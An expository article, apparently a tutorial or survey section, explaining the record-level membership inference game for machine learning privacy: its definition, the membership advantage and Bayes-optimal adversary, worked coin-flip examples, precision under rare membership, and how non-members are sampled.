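# The record-level membership inference game: random training set, white-box adversary and average-case resilience

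## Background: what membership reveals and why it is studied as a game

Membership inference is the task of determining, from a trained machine learning model, whether a particular record was in its training data. The adversary already has the record and wants to learn only whether it was used. For some datasets, that information is worth protecting. Researchers measure how well a model protects it using a game, a method borrowed from cryptography. One party draws data, trains a model and picks a record. An adversary then receives the model and the record and guesses whether the record came from the training data. *SoK* (Salem, Cherubin and colleagues, 2022), a survey of such games, describes the game in *Overfitting, robustness, and malicious algorithms* (Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues, 2020) as the most common interpretation of membership inference for single records.

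### A clinic and its model

Suppose a clinic treats people with one infectious disease and wants to predict how a new patient will respond to a drug. It has a record z = (x, y) for each past patient. The features x are what the clinic knows beforehand, such as age, laboratory values and other medicines, and the label y is the patient's response to the drug. A model is a function that takes features and returns a predicted label. A training algorithm takes a list of records and returns a model.

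The algorithm chooses among possible models by their loss, a measure of error that grows as the prediction for x moves away from the recorded y. If the label is a category (the drug worked or it did not), the usual loss is 0 for a correct prediction and 1 for a wrong one. If the label is a quantity, such as a dose, the usual loss is the squared difference, so a model that predicts 30 mg for a patient who needed 35 mg has a loss of 25 on that record. The algorithm searches for a model with low average loss on the n records in the training set, S.

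The clinic cares about future patients, and theory connects them to past ones through a population distribution, D, the probability distribution from which all records come. Loosely, D describes the patients who might come to the clinic. Yeom and colleagues assume, as most of learning theory does, that the n training records are independent draws from D. A model overfits when its loss on fresh draws from D is well above its loss on S, and an attacker can look for this difference. Clinical models are exposed to this more than most because, as *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) points out, hospital cohorts are often small and small cohorts often lead to heavy memorization.

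### What taking part gives away

The clinic's table needs no column for the diagnosis because everyone in it has the disease. So anyone who learns that a patient's record is in S learns that the patient is infected, even if the model outputs nothing about infection. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) gives a similar example, in which a model sets medicine doses for people with a particular disease.

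A good medical model reveals things even about people who were not in its training data. If the clinic discovers that a certain blood value goes with a bad reaction to the drug, anybody who knows a stranger's blood value can guess something about the stranger, who may never have set foot in the clinic. Choosing or handling the training set carefully can't prevent this, because the correlation holds across the population. The Dalenius desideratum, an old ideal in statistics, would require that a model teach nothing about the person it is applied to, and no useful model can meet it. Shokri and colleagues accept this and set such inferences aside. The clinic can control the extra exposure its own patients suffer because they took part, and membership inference isolates that exposure.

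It is hard to tell from a single patient whether a model has memorized a record or is inferring from general medical patterns. In *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025) tested a model that continues a patient's hospital history from its first part. When one prompt contained a very low count of a type of immune cell, the model predicted HIV in over 30% of its continuations. Low counts of that cell are common in people with HIV, so a doctor might have suspected the same. Another prompt described a 48-year-old with a history of falls and little else, and the model predicted alcohol abuse in 31% of continuations. The model may have memorized this record, but the prediction alone doesn't establish that. Testing for memorization requires comparing the model's behavior on people in the training data with its behavior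 on similar people outside it, and a membership game includes this comparison.

In the same experiment, the model predicted sensitive diagnoses at close to chance level when given only demographic facts such as age, and its predictions improved as the prompts grew to 50 medical codes from the patient's file. Standard membership inference requires the attacker to know even more. The adversary starts with the complete record, so an insurer with half a patient's file would not qualify. In many datasets, membership also reveals little. Learning that someone's record helped train a model for a general hospital shows only that they once went to a hospital. Johansson, Olsson and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Risks in Time Series Forecasting*, grant that membership by itself need not breach anyone's privacy. They study it because it can be used in worse attacks, such as reconstructing training data,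 and because a successful attack is evidence that the model has memorized or overfit to some degree.

### From pooled DNA to classifiers

The question is older than its machine learning form. Geneticists look for the causes of a disease by comparing people who have it with people who do not, at hundreds of thousands of positions in the genome where people commonly differ (single nucleotide polymorphisms, or SNPs). Many studies used to publish only how frequent each variant was in the whole group, partly to mask the individuals. Homer, Szelinger and colleagues (2008), in *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures*, showed that the mask does not hold. Their test needs one person's own DNA profile. For SNP number j, let Y_j be the frequency of the variant in that person (0, 0.5 or 1, since people carry two copies), M_j its frequency in the pool, and Pop_j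 its frequency in a reference population of similar ancestry. The quantity

|Y_j − Pop_j| − |Y_j − M_j|

is positive when the person is closer to the pool than to the population. One SNP is nearly worthless as evidence. But a member of the pool pulls the frequencies toward their own genotype at every SNP, and these small pulls add up: the average over s SNPs, divided by its standard error, grows roughly with the square root of s. In laboratory mixtures of DNA from more than 40 people, Homer and colleagues picked out every contributor they tested for, with no false positives, including people who supplied well under 1% of the DNA. In two-person mixtures the test also flagged close relatives of the people in the mix.

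On August 25, 2008, four days before the paper appeared, the US National Institutes of Health removed the summary files of individual studies from public access. In a fact sheet, NIH (2008) explained that an attacker would first need a profile of at least 10,000 SNPs from the person, that NIH knew of no actual misuse, and that the attacker would learn only that the profile was in the dataset and therefore belonged to, for example, its disease group or its control group. For the clinic's patients, this would reveal the diagnosis. A year later, Sankararaman, Obozinski and colleagues (2009), in *Genomic privacy and limits of individual detection in a pool*, studied the statistical power of such tests, which is the chance that they flag someone who really is in the pool, so that researchers could judge how many SNPs were safe to publish.

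Shokri and colleagues brought the problem to machine learning and describe it as essentially the one the geneticists faced. In this setting, the attacker has no table of frequencies and can only query a model of unknown structure. Their attack trains imitations of the target model to learn how such a model behaves on its own training records. It worked against commercial prediction services.

All of this evidence came from examples. A successful attack proves a leak, but a failed one proves little, because someone may later find a better attack. In 2016, Wu, Fredrikson and colleagues argued in *A Methodology for Formalizing Model-Inversion Attacks* that developing countermeasures, or even describing the danger precisely, requires more than definitions by example. Salem and colleagues trace the use of privacy games in machine learning to that paper. In its scenario, a medical clinic is about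 to publish a model, and the damage done by publishing is the difference between the adversary's success with the model and without it. Wu and colleagues focused mostly on guessing hidden attributes, such as a genetic marker, but they also list inferring participation as an example. It fits less neatly than they suggest, because their template draws the target person from the training set. Taken literally, this means the right answer to "was this person in the data?" is always yes.

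A membership game needs non-members as well as members. In *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (2017), a paper for the 2018 Computer Security Foundations conference, Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues include both by flipping a coin to decide whether the record comes from the training set S or the distribution D. The 2020 journal version keeps this game and mainly adds an analysis of models that resist deliberately altered inputs.

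### What a security game is

In *Sequences of Games*, a tutorial on cryptographic proofs, Shoup (2004) defines security through an attack game between an adversary and a benign party, the challenger. Both make random choices, so the game is a probability space in which "the adversary wins" is an event with a definite probability.

Shoup's first example is encryption. A good scheme should hide which of two messages somebody sent. The challenger generates a public key and a secret key and gives the adversary the public one. The adversary chooses two messages. The challenger flips a fair coin b to decide which message to encrypt and sends the result, and the adversary guesses b. An adversary who ignored the encrypted text would still be right half the time, so the success rate alone overstates the adversary's ability. Shoup therefore defines the advantage as the distance from one half, |Pr[correct]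 − 1/2|. Yeom and colleagues use 2·Pr[correct] − 1, which puts blind guessing at 0 and a perfect attack at 1. An adversary who is right 60% of the time has an advantage of 0.1 on Shoup's scale and 0.2 on theirs.

Privacy games do not carry over perfectly from encryption to machine learning. Cryptographers require every efficient adversary's advantage to be negligible, which means that it shrinks faster than the inverse of any polynomial as a security parameter grows. A trained model has no such parameter, so Wu and colleagues conclude that there is no asymptotic behavior to consider, and they let their adversary compute without limit. They also point out that a model must reveal something about its data to be useful, whereas an encrypted message should reveal nothing to an outsider. The outcome of a privacy game is therefore normally a number that someone has to judge, and Wu and colleagues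 hold that whether a small advantage counts as a breach depends on the context.

Defining membership inference as a game makes authors specify what they mean by a privacy claim. For example, "the clinic's model is safe against membership inference" is incomplete until we know whether the patient is chosen at random or by the adversary, who would pick the one with the strangest laboratory values. We also need to know whether the adversary has the model file or can only query the model through a web page, whether it knows the training algorithm and the population, whether it could have planted some of the training records, and which success rate counts as no better than guessing. An author who writes down a game has to specify all of these, because the challenger cannot run it otherwise. Salem and colleagues reviewed the literature up to August 2022 and found, for membership inference alone,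 variants that differ in details that can change the meaning and substantially alter the results. Two papers can therefore report opposite findings about "membership inference" and both be right.

A game does not measure harm, though. An advantage of 0.2 is the same result against a model of film ratings as against the clinic's model, but it is much worse for the people concerned when the model is the clinic's.

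### One record or one person

So far each patient has had one record, but real patients return, and the clinic may have a record for every visit. In record-level membership inference, the adversary tries to determine whether a single data point, here the record of one visit, was in S. User-level membership inference considers all of a person's data together, so the adversary tries to determine whether the clinic trained on that patient. Salem and colleagues note that privacy laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation favor the user-level approach because they concern an individual's complete data.

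Record-level and user-level membership can differ. Suppose a patient made ten visits to a clinic, which trained a model on nine of them. In the record-level game the tenth visit is a non-member, so an adversary who answers "member" loses the round, despite having correctly identified the person as a patient of the clinic. The attacker's data also matters. *User Inference Attacks on Large Language Models* (2023) uses "user-level membership inference" only when the attacker has the person's exact training samples, and "user inference" when the attacker does not need them.

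The larger problem is that weak evidence from single records adds up across a person's records, as it does when geneticists combine many SNPs. Suppose an attack on single records is right 51% of the time, an advantage of 0.02, which most people would call harmless. If a person's records are either all in S or all out, and the attack's errors on them are independent, a majority vote over 100 of those records is right about 58% of the time, and a vote over 10,000 is right about 98% of the time.

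A real dataset can contain more than ten thousand records per person. Johansson and colleagues, who write out both the record-level and the user-level game, cut brain recordings from hospital patients into short overlapping windows, which gave 14,881 records per person. They trained forecasting models on 20 people and attacked the models by multiplying the scores of all of a person's records. When the attacker could include the targets' data in training its own practice models, all but one version of a standard attack on one of the two model types identified every member with no false alarms in all five runs. They had stopped training early to limit overfitting, which should have made the attack harder. However, each run had only 20 outsiders, so the true false positive rate could still be a few percent, and the attacker held every record of every target. Neighboring windows also share 119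 of their 120 time steps, so their errors are far from independent, and the coin-flip arithmetic above overstates how much each extra record helps the attacker.

That overlap also violates the assumption that the n training records are independent draws from D. A clinic that treats each visit as a record violates it too, though less severely, and the advantage it measures in a record-level game applies only to individual visits. To measure the risk to a patient with forty visits, the clinic would have to play the user-level game.

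## The game step by step, and how it is scored

The membership experiment of Yeom and colleagues takes as input an adversary, a training algorithm, a number n and a distribution D. The challenger plays one round as follows.

1. Draw n records independently from D. These are the training set S. Run the training algorithm on S to get the model.
2. Flip a fair coin to get b, which is 0 or 1.
3. If b = 0, pick one of the n records in S at random and call it z. If b = 1, leave S alone and draw z afresh from D.
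4. Give the adversary z, the model, n and D. The adversary answers 0 ("member") or 1 ("non-member"), and wins if the answer equals b.

In the clinic example, each round starts with the challenger drawing n patients from everyone who might have come. The challenger trains a model on them, then flips the coin and chooses whose record to show. A real clinic can't redraw its patients, but the definition requires a new draw every round. The probability of a correct guess is therefore an average over all the training sets the clinic might have had, each weighted by its probability.

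Many training algorithms are random (a neural network usually starts from random parameters), and the adversary may also make random choices before answering. Every probability in the game averages over all of this randomness. The training set S is an ordered list and can contain the same record twice, since the draws are independent. Picking from S means picking a position in the list, so a record that occurs twice is twice as likely to be picked as one that occurs once.

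The adversary does not see b, the other records in S, or the position that z came from. It knows D, so it knows how common every possible record is and can draw as many new ones as it likes, which is more than any real attacker knows about human patients. Yeom and colleagues do not list the training algorithm among the adversary's inputs, while Salem and colleagues do. This difference does not matter when measuring how well the best adversary does against a given pipeline, because that adversary can have the algorithm built in.

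The adversary cannot have the training set S built in, because it is chosen before S is drawn. Aubinais, Gassiat and Piantanida (2023) explain why this order matters in *Fundamental Limits of Membership Inference Attacks on Machine Learning Models*. If the adversary were chosen after the model and its training set were fixed, the best one could have the whole training set written into its code. It would win every round, except when a fresh draw happened to repeat a training record, so the score would be the same however much or little the model leaked. The score in this game therefore applies to the training pipeline (the algorithm, D and n together), not to a single trained model.

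Neither the record z nor the model carries any information about b on its own. Since S consists of n draws from D, a record picked at random from S is itself a draw from D, so z has the same distribution for both values of b. (This assumes that non-members are drawn from all of D, including records that happen to be in S.) A patient's unusual laboratory values, for example, reveal nothing about b by themselves, because such patients are equally likely to appear as members and non-members. The model alone reveals nothing because the challenger trained it before flipping the coin. The adversary can learn about b only from the record and model together, because the record helped train the model when b = 0 and is independent of it when b = 1.

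### The same game with two candidate records

Salem and colleagues rewrite the game so that the coin flip changes the training set instead of the record shown to the adversary. The challenger draws n − 1 records from D and then two more, z0 and z1. It flips a coin b, adds z_b to the n − 1 records and trains the model on the resulting n. The adversary always receives the model and z0. That record was in the training set if b = 0, and z1 took its place if b = 1.

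The paper leaves the reader to verify that this is the same game. An adversary's guess depends only on the model and the record it sees, so the two versions are equivalent if b, the model and the shown record have the same joint distribution in both. In both versions, b is a fair coin flip. When b = 1, the model is trained on n independent draws and the shown record is one further independent draw, so the versions agree in this case.

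When b = 0, the shown record is one of the n training records. In the original game it is the record at a random position i, and in the rewritten game it is the record added last. The entries of the training list (s_1, …, s_n) are independent draws from one distribution, so swapping s_i and s_n does not change the list's distribution. If the order of the records does not affect training, the swap does not affect the model either. The pair (model, s_i) therefore has the same distribution as the pair (model, s_n). This holds for every i, so choosing i at random instead of always using the last record makes no difference.

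The argument holds only if the order of the records does not affect training. Suppose instead that the training algorithm returns a copy of the last record and ignores the rest, and that records are so varied that two draws never coincide. If the challenger in the rewritten game puts z_b at the end, the model equals z0 exactly when b = 0, so the adversary wins every round. In the original game, the shown record is last in only 1 of n member rounds, and in all the others the model is useless to the adversary. With n = 1,000, the adversary's best advantage against this algorithm is 1 in the rewritten game and 0.001 in the original.

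There are two ways to repair this. The challenger can insert z_b at a random position, which restores the original game for any training algorithm. Or we can consider only algorithms that ignore the order of the training set. Aubinais and colleagues take the second approach and assume that the algorithm's output depends only on what share of the training set each record makes up. Any algorithm that minimizes average loss over the training set satisfies this assumption. An algorithm that shuffles the training set first is also safe, since only the distribution of its output matters.

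The rewritten game replaces the question of where a record came from with the question of whether the clinic's model would look different if another patient had come instead of this one. If the model would look much the same, the adversary has little evidence on which to base a guess.

### Membership advantage

The score in this game is the membership advantage, 2·Pr[correct] − 1. Yeom and colleagues note that it equals the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. A positive here is a verdict of "member", so the true positive rate (TPR) is the chance of that verdict when b = 0, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the chance of the same verdict when b = 1. The two expressions agree because the coin is fair. Half the rounds have b = 0, and the adversary gets a share TPR of them right. The other half have b = 1, and it gets a share 1 − FPR of them right. Hence

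Pr[correct] = ½·TPR + ½·(1 − FPR) = ½ + ½·(TPR − FPR),

and doubling both sides and subtracting 1 gives

2·Pr[correct] − 1 = TPR − FPR.

An attack that labels 90% of members and 40% of non-members "member" is right in ½·0.9 + ½·0.6 = 75% of rounds, and its advantage is 0.5 by either formula. An adversary who always answers "member" has an advantage of 0, because both rates are 1. An adversary who ignores the model also has an advantage of 0, because the record alone gives no information about b. An adversary with a negative advantage could make it positive by reversing every answer, so the best achievable advantage is never below 0.

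In the rewritten game, the adversary always looks at z0. Its advantage can also be read as how much more often it says "member" when z0 was in the training set than when a stranger's record had replaced z0. Yeom and colleagues use this form, averaged over the n positions in the list, to prove a bound on the advantage.

Salem and colleagues give a more general formula for cases where an adversary with no access to the model has a success rate G other than ½. The advantage is (Pr[correct] − G)/(1 − G), which is the share of the baseline's mistakes that access to the model lets the adversary avoid. With a fair coin, G is ½ and the formula reduces to 2·Pr[correct] − 1.

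### The best possible adversary

We measure how much the pipeline leaks by the largest advantage any adversary could have, because a particular attack's advantage measures only how good that attack is. This largest advantage has an exact expression.

Suppose for simplicity that the possible models and records can be listed. Let P0(θ, z) be the probability that the adversary receives model θ and record z when b = 0, and let P1(θ, z) be the same probability when b = 1. An adversary that flips no coins is just a set B of pairs that it calls "member". Its true positive rate is the total of P0 over B, and its false positive rate is the total of P1 over B, so its advantage is

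the sum, over all pairs (θ, z) in B, of P0(θ, z) − P1(θ, z).

The way to make this sum as large as possible is obvious once it is written down. Put every pair with P0 > P1 into B and leave out every pair with P0 < P1. Pairs where the two are equal add nothing, so they can go either way. The best advantage is therefore the sum of all the positive differences. Since P0 and P1 each add up to 1, the negative differences must add up to the same amount with the opposite sign, and so

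best advantage = ½ · Σ |P0(θ, z) − P1(θ, z)|.

This is the total variation distance between the two distributions. It is 0 when they are identical and 1 when no pair can occur under both. A randomized adversary is a mixture of deterministic ones, and its advantage is an average of theirs, so it cannot beat the best of them.

Aubinais and colleagues prove the result for this game without assuming that models and records can be listed. The underlying fact is older, and *Bayesian Advantage of Re-Identification Attack in the Shuffle Model* (2025) calls it well known for any game in which a challenger draws from one of two distributions and the adversary must guess which one.

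The distance can be broken down by record. Under b = 1, the model and the record are independent. Under b = 0, the model has the distribution it would have if the training set were known to contain z. For each z, we can therefore measure how far its presence in the training set shifts the distribution of models, again in total variation. The best advantage is the average of these shifts over records drawn from D. If including one patient's record hardly changes which model the clinic is likely to publish, no adversary can do well on average, whatever its strategy or computing power.

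The optimal rule can also be written in terms of the probability that z is a member given θ and z, which is P0/(P0 + P1). The best adversary says "member" when this probability is above one half. Nobody can calculate it for a neural network, because that requires knowing how likely a random training set is to produce this exact model, both with z in the set and without it. *Practical Bayes-Optimal Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) describes an attack that estimates the probability using shadow models, which the attacker trains itself, and compares the estimate with a threshold. The approximation is coarse, but the attack matches or outperforms the leading alternatives. The true advantage of such an attack is only a lower bound on the total variation distance.

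### A model that counts coin flips

In a proof, Salem and colleagues use a pipeline simple enough to work through by hand. Each record is a fair coin flip, 0 or 1, and the "model" is K, the sum of the training records.

Let n = 2. The training list is 00, 01, 10 or 11, each with probability 1/4, so the sum K is 0, 1 or 2 with probability 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 respectively. If b = 0, the shown record comes from the list, so it is always 0 when K = 0, always 1 when K = 2, and equally likely to be 0 or 1 when K = 1. If b = 1, the shown record is a new coin flip, independent of K. The table lists every case.

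| Sum K | Record z | Probability if b = 0 | Probability if b = 1 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/8 | +1/8 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/8 | −1/8 |
| 1 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1/8 | −1/8 |
| 2 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/8 | +1/8 |

The best possible advantage is 1/4, the sum of the positive differences, so the best adversary is right in 62.5% of rounds. It answers "member" when the sum is 0 and the record is 0, or when the sum is 2 and the record is 1. When the sum is 1, its answer does not affect the advantage. Answering "non-member" there gives a true positive rate of 1/2 and a false positive rate of 1/4, while answering "member" raises them to 1 and 3/4.

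The rewritten game produces the same table. The challenger draws one flip s and then z0 and z1. If b = 0, the sum is s + z0, and the four combinations of s and z0 give the four nonzero entries in the third column. If b = 1, the sum is s + z1, which is independent of z0, and this independence gives the fourth column.

If this pipeline outputs a sum of 2, the adversary can be certain that a record of 0 is not a member, because no 0 went into the sum. A record of 1 is a member with a probability of only 2/3, because a non-member's record is also 1 half the time.

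For larger n there is no need to list the cases. Once the adversary knows K, a member is a 1 with probability K/n, and a non-member is a 1 with probability 1/2. The total variation distance between those two possibilities is |K/n − 1/2|. Averaging over the possible sums gives

best advantage = E|K − n/2| / n,

where E stands for the average over random training sets. For n = 4, the sums 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 have probabilities 1/16, 4/16, 6/16, 4/16 and 1/16, and they lie 2, 1, 0, 1 and 2 away from the middle. The average distance is 12/16, or 3/4, and dividing by 4 gives 3/16. For n = 100, the sum is on average almost exactly 4 away from 50, so the best advantage is about 0.04. The best adversary says "member" if the record is on the majority side, and it is right about 52% of the time.

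For even n, the best advantage is the number of ways to choose n/2 items out of n, divided by 2^(n+1). This formula follows from an identity that De Moivre published in 1730, which Aubinais and colleagues use for their more general calculation. The best advantage is close to 0.4/√n, so the clinic would need four times as many coin flips to halve the leak. Salem and colleagues prove that the advantage is at most 1/√n, which is 0.1 at n = 100. In their proof, the adversary sees z1 as well as z0, so the bound also holds for the ordinary adversary, who has less information.

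These values are averages over training sets that leak very different amounts. With n = 2, half of all training sets have a sum of 1, which gives the adversary no advantage, and the other half allow an advantage of 1/2. The pipeline's advantage of 1/4 is the mean of the two.

The advantage is low at n = 100 because half the population has a record identical to any given member's, not because the sum reveals little. If the challenger published the entire training list instead of a model, the adversary would still know only that a member is a 1 with probability K/n, so its best advantage would still be 0.04. No training algorithm can leak more than this in the game when the records are 100 fair coin flips.

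This protection almost disappears when records are richer. Suppose each record takes one of 10,000 equally likely values, n is still 100, and the training list is again published. The adversary says "member" if the record is on the list. It identifies every member and raises a false alarm only when a fresh draw repeats a listed value. Its advantage is the probability that a fresh draw avoids all 100 records, which is (1 − 1/10,000)^100, or about 0.99. Aubinais and colleagues give the exact maximum advantage for any list of possible records and any probabilities. The clinic's records include ages and laboratory values, so they are much closer to the 10,000-value case than to coin flips, and the clinic has to rely on its training algorithm to conceal them.

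The coin-sum pipeline is also unsafe against someone who already knows 99 of the flips, since they could subtract those flips from the sum to get the last one exactly.

### When members are rare

The fair coin makes half of all challenge records members, but members rarely make up half of the people an attacker is curious about. Jayaraman, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions*, give the example of an epidemic, where the training set is a list of patients admitted to a hospital with symptoms and the non-members are everyone else in the city or district. They change the game so that the challenge record comes from the training set with probability p, called the prior, which Yeom and colleagues fix at 1/2.

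The two error rates do not depend on p, because each describes how the adversary behaves within one group. Their difference stays the same as well. What changes is how far anyone should believe a verdict of "member". The share of such verdicts that are correct is the positive predictive value, or precision:

PPV = TPR / (TPR + γ·FPR), with γ = (1 − p)/p.

Here γ is the number of non-members per member among the candidates. The earlier attack has a true positive rate of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.4. If 5,000 of 10,000 candidates are members, it flags 4,500 members and 2,000 non-members, so 69% of its "member" verdicts are right. If only 100 of the 10,000 are members, it flags 90 members and 3,960 non-members, so about 2% of those verdicts are right. The attack, the model and the advantage of 0.5 are the same in both cases.

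Two attacks with equal advantage can also differ sharply when members are rare. The table compares this attack with a more conservative one that flags 51% of members and 1% of non-members. Both have an advantage of 0.5.

| Attack | PPV if half are members | PPV if one in ten is | PPV if one in a hundred is |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPR 0.9, FPR 0.4 | 69% | 20% | 2% |
| TPR 0.51, FPR 0.01 | 98% | 85% | 34% |

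A "member" verdict multiplies the odds of membership by the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate, which is 2.25 for the first attack and 51 for the second. The advantage is the difference between these two rates, which does not determine their ratio. This is one reason later work often reports the true positive rate at a very low false positive rate.

Jayaraman and colleagues conclude that the advantage alone is unreliable and can grossly overestimate the threat. In their example, there are 100 non-members for every member and the false positive rate is 1%. A certain privacy guarantee then permits an advantage as high as 0.98, while the PPV cannot get much above one half. The arithmetic is right, but "overestimate" is an odd word here, because a "member" verdict raises the chance that a candidate is a patient from about 1% to about 50%. That isn't proof, but it would be enough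 for an insurer who only needs a reason to refuse somebody. It seems fairer to say that the advantage measures what the model adds to the adversary's knowledge, while the PPV measures what the adversary believes in the end, which also depends on what it believed at the start.

Plain accuracy is a worse guide than either when members are rare. Chatzikokolakis, Cherubin and colleagues (2020), in *Bayes Security*, note that if one candidate in ten is a member, someone who always says "non-member" is right 90% of the time without looking at the model. They divide the best adversary's error rate by that of the best blind guess. One minus this ratio is the baseline-adjusted advantage of Salem and colleagues. Chatzikokolakis and colleagues prove that this advantage is largest when the prior is split evenly between the two secrets that are easiest to tell apart. Membership has only two secrets, in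 and out, so a fair coin is the worst case. A pipeline whose best advantage is 0.04 under a fair coin has a baseline-adjusted advantage of at most 0.04 under any other prior.

The adversary may well have less advantage when members are rare. In the coin-sum pipeline with n = 2, suppose one challenge record in ten is a member. The strongest evidence of membership the adversary can get doubles the odds from 1:9 to 2:9, a probability of about 18%. Its best policy is therefore to answer "non-member" every time, and the adjusted advantage drops from 1/4 to 0. The model is no safer, because it still shifts the adversary's beliefs as much as before, but the shift is never large enough to change the adversary's answer.

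That zero also depends on treating a missed member and a false alarm as equally bad, which few attackers would do. Aubinais and colleagues weight a correct verdict on a member λ times as much as one on a non-member. If 1% of candidates are members and λ is 99, the rarity and the extra weight cancel, and the best adversary plays exactly as it would with a fair coin. The balanced game is therefore a good model of an attacker willing to check 99 false leads to find one patient, such as a blackmailer with time to spare, but a poor model of a prosecutor.

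The precision of real attacks depends heavily on the prior. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks* (2026) recalculates the precision of published results, assuming that 10% of candidates are members. Only 16 of 61 combinations of attack and dataset keep a precision of at least 95%. This test is demanding because an attack's true positive rate must be at least 171 times its false positive rate, compared with 19 times when half the candidates are members. An attack that just reaches 95% precision when half are members falls to 68% when 10% are. The test is also lenient, because it ignores how many members an attack finds. One of the passing results had perfect precision on a set of handwritten digits after identifying a single member.

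Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues (2026) tested LiRA in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*. This leading attack compares the model's confidence on a record with that of shadow models trained with and without it. Earlier evaluations often chose the attack's decision threshold using the target model's own labeled members, which a real attacker does not have. When Jebreel and colleagues set the threshold from shadow models and assumed that at most 10% of candidates were members, the attack's precision often fell from nearly perfect to much lower levels, especially against models trained with standard precautions against overfitting. A threshold set from shadow models misses its intended false positive rate, and any extra false positives lower precision more when members are scarce. If 10% of candidates are members, an attack that catches 2% of members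 at a false positive rate of 0.1% has a precision of 69%. At a false positive rate of 0.3%, its precision is 43%.

The 10% prior is an assumption, as any other prior would be. It describes the attacker's list of candidates, which the clinic neither controls nor knows. For an insurer checking everyone in a city's population register, the prior might be one in ten thousand. For a neighbor who has twice seen the patient walk into the clinic, it is probably well above one half.

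## Drawing the challenge record from inside or outside the training set

When the coin gives b = 1, the challenger draws the challenge record from the whole of D, so the record may already be in S but still count as a non-member. An adversary who answers "member" then loses the round, even though the record is in the training data. Yeom and colleagues reject the obvious fix of drawing non-members only from outside S, because an adversary could then gain an advantage without using the model.

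### Why non-members come from the whole population

As the previous section explained, z has the same distribution for both values of b when non-members come from all of D. By Bayes' rule, an adversary who has seen z but not the model should still give each value of b a probability of ½. Any advantage must come through the model, so it can be used to measure what the model leaks.

The game in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021), the paper that introduced LiRA, also requires that the fresh record not be in the training set. The argument no longer holds under this condition, because non-members no longer follow D. Common records are likely to be in S already, so the non-members are mostly uncommon ones.

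Salem and colleagues give an example in which this matters a great deal. Suppose D gives x0 with probability ½ and each of m other values with probability 1/(2m), where m is at least n so that some value always remains outside S. The adversary ignores the model and says "member" exactly when the record is x0. Half of all members are x0, so the true positive rate is ½. The training set misses x0 with probability 1/2^n. Otherwise S contains x0, so the challenger can't use it as a non-member and the adversary raises no false alarm. The false positive rate is therefore at most 1/2^n, and the advantage is at least ½ − 1/2^n. With n = 10 that is about 0.499, so the adversary is right in about 75% of rounds, even if the model contains no information about S. Under the rule of Yeom and colleagues, half of the non-members are also x0, and the same adversary has an advantage of 0.

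The effect of the choice of rule depends on μ, the probability that a fresh draw from D is already in S. If the records in a given training set have total probability s, excluding them moves that probability onto the remaining records, which changes an adversary's false positive rate by at most s. The average of s over all training sets is μ, so an adversary's advantage differs by at most μ between the two games. In the example above, μ is about ½ or more, but with 10,000 equally likely values and n = 100, it is about 0.01. The main example of Carlini and colleagues uses small color photographs, which rarely repeat exactly, and draws non-members from a random half of the collection that the model did not train on, so their measurements would hardly change under the other rule.

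### How high the advantage can go

Drawing from all of D also has a drawback. The adversary gets no credit for recognizing a fresh draw that happens to be in S, so Yeom and colleagues conclude that the highest possible advantage is 1 − μ. If the training list is published, an adversary reaches this maximum by answering "member" for every record on it, as in the earlier example with 10,000 values.

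But the adversary does not have to say "member" for every record on the list, and sometimes it does better when it doesn't. If the list consists of four fair coin flips, a fresh flip is missing from it only when all four came out the other way. This has probability 1/16, so 1 − μ is 1/16. The previous section found that the best adversary against the sum of four flips reaches 3/16, which is three times the supposed maximum of 1 − μ.

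The extra advantage comes from repeated values. All four flips agree with probability 1/8. The adversary then says "member" to the value on the list and "non-member" to the other, for an advantage of ½. Weighted by its probability, this case contributes 1/16, which is the whole of 1 − μ. Three flips agree and one differs with probability ½. Both values are then on the list, so checking whether a value is on it doesn't help. But three quarters of members have the majority value and only half of fresh draws do, so an adversary who says "member" only to the majority value has an advantage of ¼. This case contributes another 1/8. A two-two split contributes nothing, so the total is 3/16.

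Aubinais and colleagues prove the general formula. Let p_k be the probability of the k-th possible value and B_k the number of times it occurs in S. The highest advantage against any training algorithm is

½ · Σ E|B_k/n − p_k|.

The best adversary against a published list says "member" when a value's share of the list, B_k/n, is larger than its share of the population, p_k. If no value has a probability above 1/n, a single appearance on the list is enough to justify "member", so checking the list is the best strategy and the formula gives exactly 1 − μ. If some value is more common than that, it will sometimes appear on the list but less often than expected. The best adversary then says "non-member" even though the record is on the list, and the maximum is above 1 − μ.

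Yeom and colleagues add that μ is likely to be exceedingly small in real settings. This is true of records with laboratory values, but many real tables are coarser. If the clinic keeps 1,000 records, each consisting of one of ten age bands, a sex, and whether the drug worked, and all 40 combinations are equally common, then 1 − μ is about one in a hundred billion. An auditor who took 1 − μ as the limit on the adversary's advantage would call the pipeline perfectly safe, although the true maximum is about 0.08.

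Even 0.08 is small for a pipeline that could publish its whole table. Aubinais and colleagues show that the maximum is at most C/(2√n), where C is the sum of √(p_k(1 − p_k)) over all values and measures how varied the records are. For the 40 combinations, this limit is 0.10. A clinic that rounds its data before training therefore limits what any training algorithm can leak in this game, but also gives the algorithm less to learn from.

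### When members and non-members come from different places

Bayes' rule gave ½ only because members and non-members have the same distribution. If members come from D and non-members from another distribution, an adversary who looks at the record alone can reach an advantage equal to the total variation distance between the two distributions. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CheckMIABench*, give an extreme case in which every training text, and no other text, begins with the same phrase, so anyone can pick out the members by reading the first few words.

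Someone who trains a small model can draw members and non-members from the same distribution by splitting a dataset at random and training on one part. Researchers who study large language models often can't, because the developer trained the model once, on data it may not have disclosed, and didn't hold out a matching set. They instead assemble members and non-members afterward, usually by date. The WikiMIA benchmark, for example, takes its members from Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 and its non-members from pages dated 2023 or later.

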